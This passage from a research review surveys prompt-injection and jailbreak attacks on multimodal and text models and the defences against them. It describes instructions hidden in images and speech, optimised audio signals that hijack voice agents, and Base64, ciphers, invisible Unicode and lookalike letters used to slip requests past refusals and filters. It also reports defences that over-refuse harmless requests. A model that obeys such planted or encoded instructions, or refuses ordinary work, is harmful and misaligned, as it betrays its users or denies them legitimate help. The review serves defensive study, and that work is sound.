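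Placement and wording also matter. When Liu and colleagues put the instruction on its own page and worded it to refer to the user's question, Qwen followed it far more often. With an ordinary phrase as the marker, Qwen obeyed the format instruction 73.9% of the time when it appeared in an image and 68.9% when it appeared in text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Instructions and evidence in speech

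Zhang and colleagues repeated the DirectInject test with speech. They converted the untrusted document into a recording and gave the model no transcript. On GPT-Audio-Mini, 27.3% of the attacks succeeded as text and 1.3% as speech. On Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 50.5% succeeded as text and 15.8% as speech.

These rates appear to count each of the 392 attempts separately, so they are not comparable with the image rates. The service running the Qwen model also rejected 56 of the text attacks before they reached the model. The published success rate of 50.5% is consistent with the researchers counting these as failed attacks. If they did, about 59% of the text attacks that reached the model succeeded, and the gap is wider than the published rates indicate.

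The same rejections may explain why Qwen seemed to do its legitimate task better with speech (93.4%) than with text (82.1%). If the rejected attempts also counted as failed tasks, Qwen succeeded in about 96% of the remaining text attempts.

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, studied conflicting information instead of conflicting instructions. Each model received a recording of a sentence and a transcript with one detail changed, then answered a question about that detail. The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and told the model to rely on the recording. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 23.2% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, the rates were 1.6% and 0.9%.

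Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so it had usually interpreted the speech correctly. But these models are older, and accepting a written detail as true is different from following a written instruction.

The results for images are also mixed when the conflict is about facts. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models pictures with false captions and found that some favoured the image and others the caption. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) attributes much of the preference for text to the text being stronger evidence. That explanation works less well for Zhang and colleagues' harmless pairs, because "answer in French" is not evidence of anything. Studies of belief therefore give only limited support to the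 claim that models obey images and speech less than text.

### What drawing the text costs

Pictionary makes some models worse at work that requires exact copying. Zhang and colleagues measured this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with either form of input, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

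To edit a file, the agent must quote the existing code exactly, so a single misread character makes the edit fail. The share of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits that failed because the quoted code was not in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The agent can retry a failed edit, which is probably why the share of solved tasks fell much less. With 100 tasks, chance alone could produce a drop of 9 or 10 points for a single model, but the jump in failed edits suggests that the drop is real.

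On a customer-service benchmark, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. Across these two benchmarks, using the models cost about 26% to 55% more because the companies charge more for an image than for the text it replaces. When the researchers put each long tool result in a single image, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 14% of its legitimate tasks instead of 90%, mostly because the service rejected the oversized images. Splitting the text across several images raised this to 99%.

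Liu and colleagues also found that some models did worse from images than from text on questions that required combining two passages. On a scale that measures word overlap with the correct answer, Qwen scored 59.2 from text and 36.7 from images. Three of the other five models scored no lower from images.

### Does text-centred training cause the gap?

Zhang and colleagues think the gap comes from how developers train models to follow instructions. Most of this training uses text, while images usually appear as material to describe or answer questions about. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest the same explanation in *Repeat-After-Me* but do not test it.

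Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a base model, previously trained only to continue text, to follow requests. The table shows how often attacks from DirectInject succeeded.

| Model | Text, before | Text, after | Image, before | Image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
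| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Tuning increased obedience to text more than obedience to images in every model, and the difference was very large for Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B. But base models that rarely called the attacker's tool had little room for a gap between text and images, so their low rates do not show that they treated the two alike. InternVL3.5-38B was the only base model that often obeyed. Its gap was already 47.6 points, and tuning widened it by only 4.7 points.

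The paper's appendix therefore says that tuning amplifies the gap, but does not claim that tuning is necessary for a gap to exist. The tuned versions also differ from the base models in everything else the developers did after initial training.

The researchers then trained three open models on harmless instructions rendered as images. They used about 15,000 instructions whose constraints a program can check. Another model wrote the answers, and 12,379 of these met every constraint. After the three models had trained on the images and these answers, the success rates of image attacks against them on DirectInject rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

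The training data contained no attacks, so the models were not trained to obey planted instructions. The researchers also left each model's image encoder unchanged, so the change must lie in how the language model uses what it receives from the image. Billa's experiment with speech gave a similar result. Retraining the language model in a speech system made the system follow false transcripts less, while retraining only the component that connects audio to the language model made the system follow them more.

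This is better evidence than the comparison of base and tuned models, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a matching set of models on the same instructions as text, or measure obedience to text after the training. Extra practice at following instructions may have made the models more obedient in general, or weakened earlier training against injections. If obedience to text rose by the same 13 to 19 points, the gap did not shrink.

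Developers may also have deliberately trained some models to ignore instructions in images, as OpenAI's 2025 rule requires. That would create a modality gap that could persist even with much more image training, as long as developers kept enforcing the rule.

The way models encode images may be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues prevented the rest of Qwen's network from using the positions that held a planted instruction. In text this stopped the attack completely. In images it reduced the success of the marker instruction only from 53.1% to 46.9%, and the researchers had to block the whole page to stop it, because the image encoder had spread the instruction across the page. This difference doesn't explain why models would obey a spread-out instruction less.

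Training mainly on text probably contributes to the gap in obedience, since more training on instructions drawn as images made models obey them more. How much it contributes is unknown. A better test would train copies of one base model on the same instructions, presented as text, as images or as both, and then measure how well each copy obeys both forms.

### Models that operate screens

More and more models learn to operate computers from screenshots. Zhang and colleagues expect this training to shrink the modality gap, because the model learns to act on words in pictures. Their experiment with drawn instructions supports this, but the drawn instruction was the user's whole request, whereas a screen agent usually gets its task as text and uses the screen to find the right button or field.

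Screen training could therefore teach a model to use words in images without treating them as commands. This is more likely if some screens contain planted instructions and training rewards the model for ignoring them, much like the training on image conflicts. If training only rewards finishing the task, a model may learn to follow any instruction in a dialogue box, since that is how to make progress on most ordinary screens. In that case, the gap will probably narrow unless developers train against this behavior.

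None of these experiments measured the same model before and after training to operate screens. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on screenshots of mobile apps containing planted instructions and found all five vulnerable. But these agents used general vision-language models rather than models built specifically to operate screens.

### Why pictures can still weaken refusals

Earlier research suggested that putting harmful requests in images helps attackers. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) summarises two such results. FigStep, the drawn-request attack that Sansoterra and colleagues also used, succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models. On the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, typographic images raised the attack success rate from 5% to 77%. *Text2VLM* (2025) also found that harmful content weakened the safety of the models it tested more when presented in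 typographic images than as equivalent text.

These are jailbreaks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing harmful content and obeying an instruction are separate behaviours. Both can be weaker for images, and weaker refusal helps an attacker while weaker obedience hinders one. For example, a hypothetical model might act on every typed instruction except the 90% of harmful ones it refuses, so 10% of typed harmful requests succeed. If the same model follows only 40% of instructions in pictures, and refuses half of the harmful ones it would otherwise follow, 20% of harmful requests in pictures succeed. Using a picture would then double the success rate of harmful requests but cut that of harmless planted instructions from 100% to 40%.

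The typed message can make the difference even larger. In a jailbreak test, it often tells the model to do what the picture says, as it did in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, which gives the picture's instructions the user's authority. In a prompt injection, the user has asked for something else.

More recent results also show that images do not always weaken refusals. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts as text and as images. The prompts succeeded much more often as text on GPT-4o (35.6%, against at most 7.7% as images) and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (46.6%, against at most 21.6%). The difference was smaller on Mistral-Large-3 and almost absent on Qwen3-VL-4B. The prompts came from a collection of attacks designed for text, so the comparison may favour text. For one type, strings that a program had optimised to break models, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from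 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that the kind of image attached to a typed harmful request hardly affected five of the ten models. A harmful image cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals from 90.7% to 76.9%, while any image made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) also found that merely attaching an image made some models more cautious about borderline requests, by 23 to 51 points. Whether an image helps a jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the model, and it is weak evidence of whether that model will obey planted instructions.

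### When the untrusted content is already a picture

Pictionary can only convert text, so it does nothing when the untrusted content is a screenshot, a scanned letter or a photograph, because the attacker's words are already in an image. Zhang and colleagues state this limit. Pictionary would not have stopped the attacks in Patel's picture or Rehberger's robot cartoon.

Chen and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on 100 questions about document images. The attacker controlled only the image, and the user typed an ordinary question about the document. On three leading commercial models, earlier methods made the model call the attacker's tool at most 18% of the time. Chen and colleagues had another language model repeatedly revise the text in the image based on the target's replies, which raised the success rate to 47% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and to 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the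 goal was to reveal private information from the system message, at least 90% of attacks succeeded on each model.

Adding an image can also make a text attack more effective. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, a software agent, connected to a public Discord channel. Attacks using only text never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even after extensive optimisation, but a message combining text and an image succeeded in 90% of cases. The modality gap compares the same instruction in two forms, so it does not mean that the best attack using an image will be weaker than the best one using text alone.

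### Repeated attempts

A defence that stops most attacks can still fail if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 10%, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 65% of the time.

Attempts against the same model and task have a lot in common, so they may not be independent. Suppose the model always obeys in 10% of situations and never in the other 90%. The average success rate is still 10%, but repeating the attack in the same situation does not help, so the chance of success after ten attempts is also 10%. Real attempts probably fall between this case and full independence. The attacker may also learn from failures and improve, or have to stop early if somebody notices the attempts.

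Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 show how far off the formula can be. Their initial attack made the model call the tool in 6% of cases. If attempts were independent, ten would have reached 46%, and hundreds would have succeeded in almost every case. With up to 1,600 attempts per case, all refined using feedback, the attack succeeded in 47% of cases and failed on every attempt in the rest.

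When Liu and colleagues tried up to eight versions of the marker instruction, the gap between text and images shrank from 37 points to 3 on Qwen, but GPT-5-nano still had a statistically significant gap after all eight.

The formula also requires p, the success rate of a single attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5's 9.5% in the pooled test is the share of combinations in which at least one of a large collection of attacks worked, so it already includes many attempts. Using it as p would count those attempts twice.

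An attacker who doesn't care which assistant obeys can try many assistants once each. At a 10% success rate, trying 1,000 assistants would yield 100 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the attacker sends the same picture to all of them, defenders can look for near-duplicates, which helped filters catch image spam.

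## Tests of defences against instructions in images, audio and video

An image that an attacker sends only once has no near-duplicates to compare it with, so a defence must either recognise the instruction inside it or keep the model from following that instruction. Whether a defence can recognise the instruction depends on how the image, recording or video conveys it.

### Words, optimised signals and wordless pictures

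The simplest attacks use legible text in an image or video, or spoken words in a recording. Some attackers make the words hard for people to notice, but software that reads text or transcribes speech may still recover them.

An attacker can also optimise a photograph or recording instead of hiding words in it. A program makes many small changes until the model responds as the attacker wants. The result looks or sounds ordinary to a person, and OCR or a speech recogniser finds no instruction in it.

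Pictures can also convey an instruction through symbols, arrows or a sequence of drawings. People can understand these, and a capable vision-language model may too, but OCR returns no text.

### Attacks from 2023 to 2026

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, attacked two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Simply adding text to an image or speech to a recording did not work, but adding optimised signals did. One recording made PandaGPT give a phishing message when the user asked about the sound, and some images changed how LLaVA talked for the rest of the conversation.

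These were proofs of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed access to the models' internal parameters, set no limit on how much they altered a file, and reported examples but no success rates. They expected plain text in an image to work on models trained to read it, and GPT-4V did follow the instructions in Patel's picture that same year.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often instructions written as legible text in everyday photographs worked on GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model. Plainly visible instructions succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. When the researchers made the text hard for people to see, their best method reached 64% and their worst no more than 10%. None of 800 attempts worked at the smallest of five text sizes, and 303 did at the largest.

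Nagaraja and colleagues sent the model only the image, with no typed request, so there was no other instruction for it to follow. Zhang and colleagues found that models nearly always follow an instruction when it is the only one. The success rates in the Nagaraja tests are therefore better evidence of whether GPT-4-turbo could read the text than of whose instructions it prioritised.

For audio, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested optimised signals on 13 open models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker controlled only the recording and did not know what the user would ask. The signals were meant to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing to help to emailing the user's calendar entries to the attacker. The researchers tested them with requests they had not used to create the signals. Average success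 across the six kinds was 79% to 96%, except on SpeechGPT, where it was 15% to 42%.

Creating these signals requires access to a model's parameters, but the signals also worked on related commercial systems. The researchers sent recordings that had succeeded on open models to voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. On two agents closely related to the open models, success rates ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on the goal. On a larger Mistral model that shared only the audio component, they ranged from 14% to 65%. Because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked, a new recording would probably do worse.

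Longer recordings were harder to attack. With a 15-second signal, the attack's success rate on one model fell from 97% for one-minute clips to 58% for ten-minute clips. Doubling the signal to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute rate to 89%.

### Transcribing first, then screening the text

A text guard model that receives the output of OCR or a speech recogniser is the direct descendant of the OCR plug-ins for email. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend OCR-based detection but did not test it. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compare many defences for images, audio and video, but not this one. None of these studies therefore gives the guard model's detection rate, false positive rate or delay.

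In the mail tests, SpamAssassin often passed an email even after its plug-in had found a keyword, which suggests measuring separately how well a defence reads text and how well it judges that text. False positives may be harder to avoid for an assistant than for a mail filter, because road signs, manuals, recipes and to-do lists all contain instructions, and a guard that flagged every command would block them. A useful test would include many such pictures, along with what the user wanted done with them.

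A one-minute video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and running OCR on all of them could be slow. If the guard checks only some frames, those need to include every frame the model will see, or an instruction can reach the model unchecked.

A developer could also replace the image or recording with its transcript instead of only screening it. This would remove most optimised signals, unless they also worked on the recogniser, but the model would lose anything the transcript leaves out. Legible instructions could become more dangerous, since in the test by Liu and colleagues, Qwen followed far more of them as OCR text than as images.

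### Guards that work on the recording itself

A multimodal guard model examines the image or recording directly. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) tested VoiceShield, a classifier based on the speech-recognition model Whisper, by placing it in front of ten open audio models. They used a speech synthesiser to voice 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For comparison, they tried a system message that told the models to be careful. The table shows average rates across the models.

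| Test | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Spoken jailbreak text | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request framed as a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 changes to the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
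| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the spoken jailbreak texts, and its check took 0.136 seconds. But it hardly helped when the attacker tried 20 ways of speaking the same request and needed only one to work. Across the five kinds of attack, it lowered the average success rate from 24.5% to 16.5% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%. The system message stopped more attacks, but with it the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

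These attacks were jailbreaks, so the guard only had to detect harmful speech. A planted instruction may be harmless in itself, so a guard would need information about what the user asked for and where the recording came from to detect it. For example, if someone in a recorded meeting says to email the minutes to a colleague, an assistant should do so only if the user asked it to act on the meeting's decisions.

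Feng and colleagues also describe ShieldVLM, a guard for images with text, and SALMONN-Guard, a guard for audio with text, but did not include them in the experiment. VoiceShield's results do not show how well those guards would work.

### Detecting optimised audio

Chen and colleagues tried five countermeasures against their optimised recordings, two of which relied on the model's own judgement. Adding examples of attacks to the prompt lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most goals. Asking the model to compare its answer with the user's request detected 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. This check rarely detected attacks that made the model refuse to help, because a refusal looks like an ordinary answer.

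Two other countermeasures relied on optimised signals being fragile. The first hid part of the recording and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At its best setting, a threshold that flagged 21% of clean recordings would still miss about 21% of attacks. The second applied filters and other distortions to the recording and separated attacks from clean recordings only slightly better than guessing.

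The fifth examined the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. Attacked recordings drew attention away from the user's request. A detector trained on this difference found 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks.

That second figure depends on how common attacks are. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it found if one recording in 1,000 were an attack.

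The researchers then adapted their attack to evade the detector by making the attack draw less attention to the recording. The share of attacks the detector missed rose from 7% to 31%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

### ARGUS: steering the model while it answers

ARGUS, a defence by Lu and colleagues, changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The researchers recorded activations when the model answered the user's question and when it followed the planted instruction instead. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart, and in most layers it was nearly always right.

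The two sets of answers came from different collections and probably also differed in length and style, which could have made them easier for the probe to tell apart. The next experiment gives better evidence. The model followed the user more often when the researchers moved its activations in one direction, and the attacker more often when they moved them in the other.

ARGUS uses this in three stages:

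- **Detection.** A probe in an early layer checks whether the input contains a planted instruction. If not, the model answers normally.
- **Steering.** For each token of the answer, ARGUS moves the activations in some middle layers towards following the user.
- **Final check.** A probe in a later layer checks the finished answer. If the model still seems to be following the attacker, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

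Too much steering makes the answers worse, so ARGUS calculates how much each token needs. For an activation a, the probe gives a score s = w·a + b, where w and b are numbers learned in training. A positive score means that the model is following the attacker. The amount of steering is

α = max(0, (s + τ) / ‖w‖²)

where τ is a safety margin and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in w. ARGUS subtracts αw from the activation, which lowers the score to −τ. In an invented example with s = 2, τ = 3 and ‖w‖² = 25, α is 0.2 and the new score is 2 − 0.2 × 25 = −3. If the score were already −4, α would be zero and ARGUS would change nothing. The first token gets a fixed amount, to point the answer in the right direction from the start.

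Several directions can separate the two behaviours, but some harm the model's answers more than others. The researchers therefore also trained ARGUS to combine these directions in the way that best preserved correct answers to the user.

The tests of ARGUS used Qwen2-VL-7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio, with 1,000 test items for each. The attacks simply added a block of text beside a picture, a short clip of text to a video, or a spoken passage to a recording. Each cell in the table gives the results for images, video and audio, in that order.

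| Defence | Attack success (%) | Correct answers, attacked media (%) | Correct answers, clean media (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 / 28.2 / 12.6 | 30.9 / 25.4 / 45.6 | 49.6 / 37.6 / 65.7 |
| Warning in the system message | 10.7 / 26.9 / 27.9 | 38.2 / 25.4 / 7.5 | 42.7 / 37.0 / 63.8 |
| Order to ignore instructions in the media | 31.5 / 32.9 / 28.0 | 24.5 / 21.8 / 24.3 | 49.4 / 36.1 / 65.7 |
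| Random noise | 7.6 / 9.6 / 0.0 | 34.3 / 18.7 / 42.8 | 46.8 / 23.3 / 41.0 |
| Editing the instruction out | 0.0 / 1.5 / – | 48.5 / 32.5 / – | 49.3 / 32.9 / – |
| Training against attacks | 2.3 / 1.6 / 1.4 | 41.1 / 35.9 / 55.8 | 40.7 / 37.2 / 60.9 |
| ARGUS | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 46.3 / 37.8 / 58.0 | 49.6 / 37.6 / 65.7 |

ARGUS stopped almost every attack without reducing accuracy on clean media, and added 3 to 6 milliseconds per item. Using another model to edit out the instruction worked slightly better on images, but took about 13 seconds per image and nearly ten minutes per video. Telling the model to ignore instructions in images, audio or video made attacks more successful in all three, perhaps by drawing its attention to them.

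Without the final check, 4.3% of image attacks succeeded, compared with 0.1% for the full system. When the check is triggered, the user gets no answer, which may be acceptable for a rare attack but not for an ordinary question.

The test attacks also had little variety. All 1,000 items for each medium used the same kind of instruction, which was to print a random string of characters. The wording differed from that of the training attacks, and ARGUS also worked on three other models. But the early detector recognised every attack in the main test, which suggests that these attacks were easy to recognise.

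### ERASE: training on what the model would have said

ERASE, which Hong and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the model through training, so it needs no detector or steering when the model is in use. It starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays unchanged and receives the image, recording or video with the planted instruction erased. A white patch replaces pictured text, silence replaces speech, and black frames replace text in a video. The student receives the version that still contains the instruction.

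The student writes an answer to the user's question. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, given the same answer so far. It then adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Because the model learns from a copy of itself, the method is called self-distillation. The difference to be reduced is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

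where P(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, Q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible. The teacher gives 90% to the right answer and 10% to the attacker's word, while the student gives 20% and 80%. The difference is 0.9 × ln 4.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.125, or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 88% and 12%, the difference falls to about 0.002.

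When the planted instruction doesn't affect the next token, the two copies initially agree, so the student has nothing to correct there. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the attack changes the answer. The student's input also contains everything in the picture or recording that the user might ask about, so the student doesn't learn to disregard the whole file.

Hong and colleagues tested ERASE on Lu and colleagues' benchmark, using two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts images, video and audio. The table shows the results for the smaller model, again in that order. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are training methods from earlier work on injections in text. The researchers applied them to the same media.

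| Defence | Attack success (%) | Correct answers, attacked media (%) | Correct answers, clean media (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 / 26.9 / 8.5 | 42.6 / 20.2 / 25.9 | 51.7 / 38.0 / 60.6 |
| Random noise | 0.0 / 9.9 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 18.0 / 33.7 | 39.1 / 26.4 / 34.5 |
| ARGUS | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 49.8 / 36.8 / 33.1 | 51.7 / 37.6 / 59.4 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 50.2 / 35.3 / 54.0 | 51.1 / 36.6 / 57.1 |
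| SecOPD | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 51.7 / 36.6 / 58.5 | 51.6 / 37.2 / 59.4 |
| ERASE | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 54.1 / 39.4 / 60.1 | 52.0 / 38.9 / 61.2 |

ERASE stopped every attack, and the model it protected answered attacked items about as well as the undefended model answered clean ones. SecOPD did nearly as well. ERASE gave more correct answers than SecOPD on attacked media in five of the six combinations of model size and medium, but the difference was always less than 3 points, which could be due to chance in any one comparison of 1,000 items.

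Attack success rates on the original test hardly distinguish the trained defences, since even adding random noise reduced the rate to zero on images and audio. A second test, with 75 new instructions such as changing the language of the answer, was harder. On the larger model, 52.5% of these audio attacks succeeded without a defence, 6.7% with ARGUS and 0.2% with ERASE. The rate with ARGUS had been 0.1% on the original test. Another model scored the answers in the second test, so small differences are uncertain, but that does not explain the increase for ARGUS.

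ERASE had little effect on the model's other abilities. The small model's average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58.5% to between 57.8% and 58.2% after training. Errors in transcribing speech rose from 7.9% of words to at most 8.9%.

Giving the teacher a recording with silence in place of the instruction, as the standard method does, reduced the student's transcription errors. When the researchers gave the teacher the original recording instead, the student still resisted every audio attack, but its transcription error rate was 22.1%, compared with 8.8% for the standard method. The original recording is shorter than the attacked one, so the student had to imitate answers to a recording that had different timing as well as no attack.

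### Did ARGUS really make the model worse?

ARGUS performed much worse in the retest than in the original paper. On attacked audio, the smaller model answered 33.1% of questions correctly with ARGUS, compared with 60.6% on clean audio without a defence. In the original test, Kimi-Audio scored 58.0% on attacked audio and 65.7% on clean audio. ARGUS needs different settings for each model, so part of the gap may come from the difference in models or from how well the retest's researchers tuned ARGUS, which competes with their own method.

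Hong and colleagues also measured how much the planted instruction still influenced the model by comparing its predictions for attacked and erased recordings. The difference was 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 (82% of that) with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. But ARGUS is meant to steer the model only when it detects an attack, so the steering itself can make the two sets of predictions differ, and the measure does not isolate the attack's influence on a model with ARGUS.

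The largest losses were on ordinary text problems. The smaller model solved 74.8% of a set of school mathematics problems without a defence, but 13.7% with the image version of ARGUS and 3.3% with the audio version. The final check replaced 82.9% and 96.0% of the answers with refusals, respectively, although ARGUS had not steered the model.

This does not match the original design, in which the final probe runs only after the first stage has detected an attack. Hong and colleagues say they approximated that design by applying the probe to answers generated beforehand. Their version may therefore have refused answers that the original would not have checked. Still, the result shows that the probe is unreliable on unfamiliar tasks, so if the first stage raises a false alarm, the user could lose a correct answer.

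### Which attacks each defence can recognise

The table shows what each defence can recognise in principle, and where researchers have tested it.

| Defence | Legible text or speech | Optimised signals | Wordless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR or transcription with a text guard | Yes, if clear enough | No | No |
| Multimodal guard | Yes | Only if trained on similar signals | Possibly |
| Attention detector | Not tested | Yes, in audio | Not tested |
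| ARGUS | Yes, tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ERASE | Yes, tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The largest gap is in testing wordless pictures. None of these studies measured how often they work as attacks or how well any defence stops them. A multimodal guard might understand such a picture, but it would still have to decide whether the picture is an instruction to the assistant or simply shows something, and a planted instruction can look much like an assembly diagram.

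ARGUS could in principle cover all three kinds of attack, because it acts on the model's behaviour after the model has taken in the image or recording. But its probes were trained on plain words, so an optimised signal may produce activations that were not in their training data. If the first probe misses the signal, the steering does not start.

ERASE's training needs a separate region to erase, but an optimised signal can run through the whole recording, and a wordless instruction may be part of the picture the user is asking about. For optimised signals, researchers could instead give the teacher the original recording. This might avoid the loss of transcription accuracy seen with inserted speech, because the original can be the same length as the attacked recording. None of these studies reports testing this.

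### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that testing against a fixed set of attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. They used automated search and human testers to adapt attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

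A fixed test measures the average success of attacks that somebody prepared without knowing how the defence works. An attacker can discard the failures, study what gets through and reuse it. If a defence stops 999 of 1,000 prepared attacks, its measured failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works may succeed every time in similar situations.

Nasr and colleagues did not test ARGUS or ERASE, so their results don't show that either would fail. But neither defence was tested against an adaptive attack in its own paper. Lu and colleagues used one fixed kind of attack, and Hong and colleagues state that they have not evaluated adaptive attacks. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts put the true success rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those tested. The attack success rate against ARGUS rose from 0.1% to 6.7% with more varied instructions, even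 though these were not designed to defeat it.

The tests of VoiceShield included repeated attempts with different voices, but no attack designed around its weaknesses. Of the defences tested here, only the attention detector was tested against an attack designed to evade it. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues used such an attack on Pictionary.

An adaptive test of ARGUS would have to include attacks designed to evade the first probe, because the other two stages depend on it. For ERASE, the obvious first test is an instruction that overlaps with information the user needs, because its training used only instructions that researchers could cleanly erase.

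## Studies of encoded text and documents with hidden text

Filters and human readers can also miss instructions that arrive as text. An attacker can encode the words, so that the filter checks jumbled characters that the model then decodes. An attacker can also hide words in a document, so that people looking at the page don't see them but software still extracts them for the model.

### Codes and invisible characters

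A standard encoding such as Base64 rewrites data using 64 common characters, so that "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Programs use it to send files through channels built for text, and anyone can reverse it. A cipher changes letters by a rule. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Another method replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, so that a person can still read the word but a program that compares characters finds no match.

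Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, includes some invisible characters. Two of them can stand for the 0 and 1 of a binary code, and one disused set has a counterpart for each letter of the English alphabet. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and formatting characters tested had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file. Other programs may display some of these, so no list of invisible characters is valid for every program.

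According to a survey of prompt injection, *SoK* (2026), detectors often classify only plain and mostly English text, and training against attacks includes few encoded examples.

### Abilities that safety training does not cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why encoded requests get past a model's refusals. Developers first train a model on an enormous variety of text, from which it may learn to read Base64. They then teach it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller, narrower set of examples, which probably contains no Base64. The model can therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation.

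Researchers tested 32 harmful requests in the spring of 2023, both in plain text and in Base64. GPT-4 complied with 3% of them in plain text and 34% when both the request and the answer had to be in Base64. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the time, complied with none in plain text and 38% in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read Base64. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so these rates are of historical interest.

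The experiment also supports the explanation less directly than one would think from the headline figures. When only the request was in Base64 and the answer could be plain, GPT-4 complied with three requests (9%) and Claude with none. Most of the effect therefore depended on encoding the answer as well. Safety training may not have covered encoded answers either, but Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data to find out. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently understood.

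### Refusing the code instead of the request

In a more recent paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Base64 jailbreaks had a limited effect on two Qwen2.5 models. About 21% of the answers from the 14-billion-parameter model and 18% from the 32-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64.

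A model may refuse an encoded harmful request without recognising the harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed Pictionary, tested this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, each in plain text and with lookalike letters. The table shows how often the models refused.

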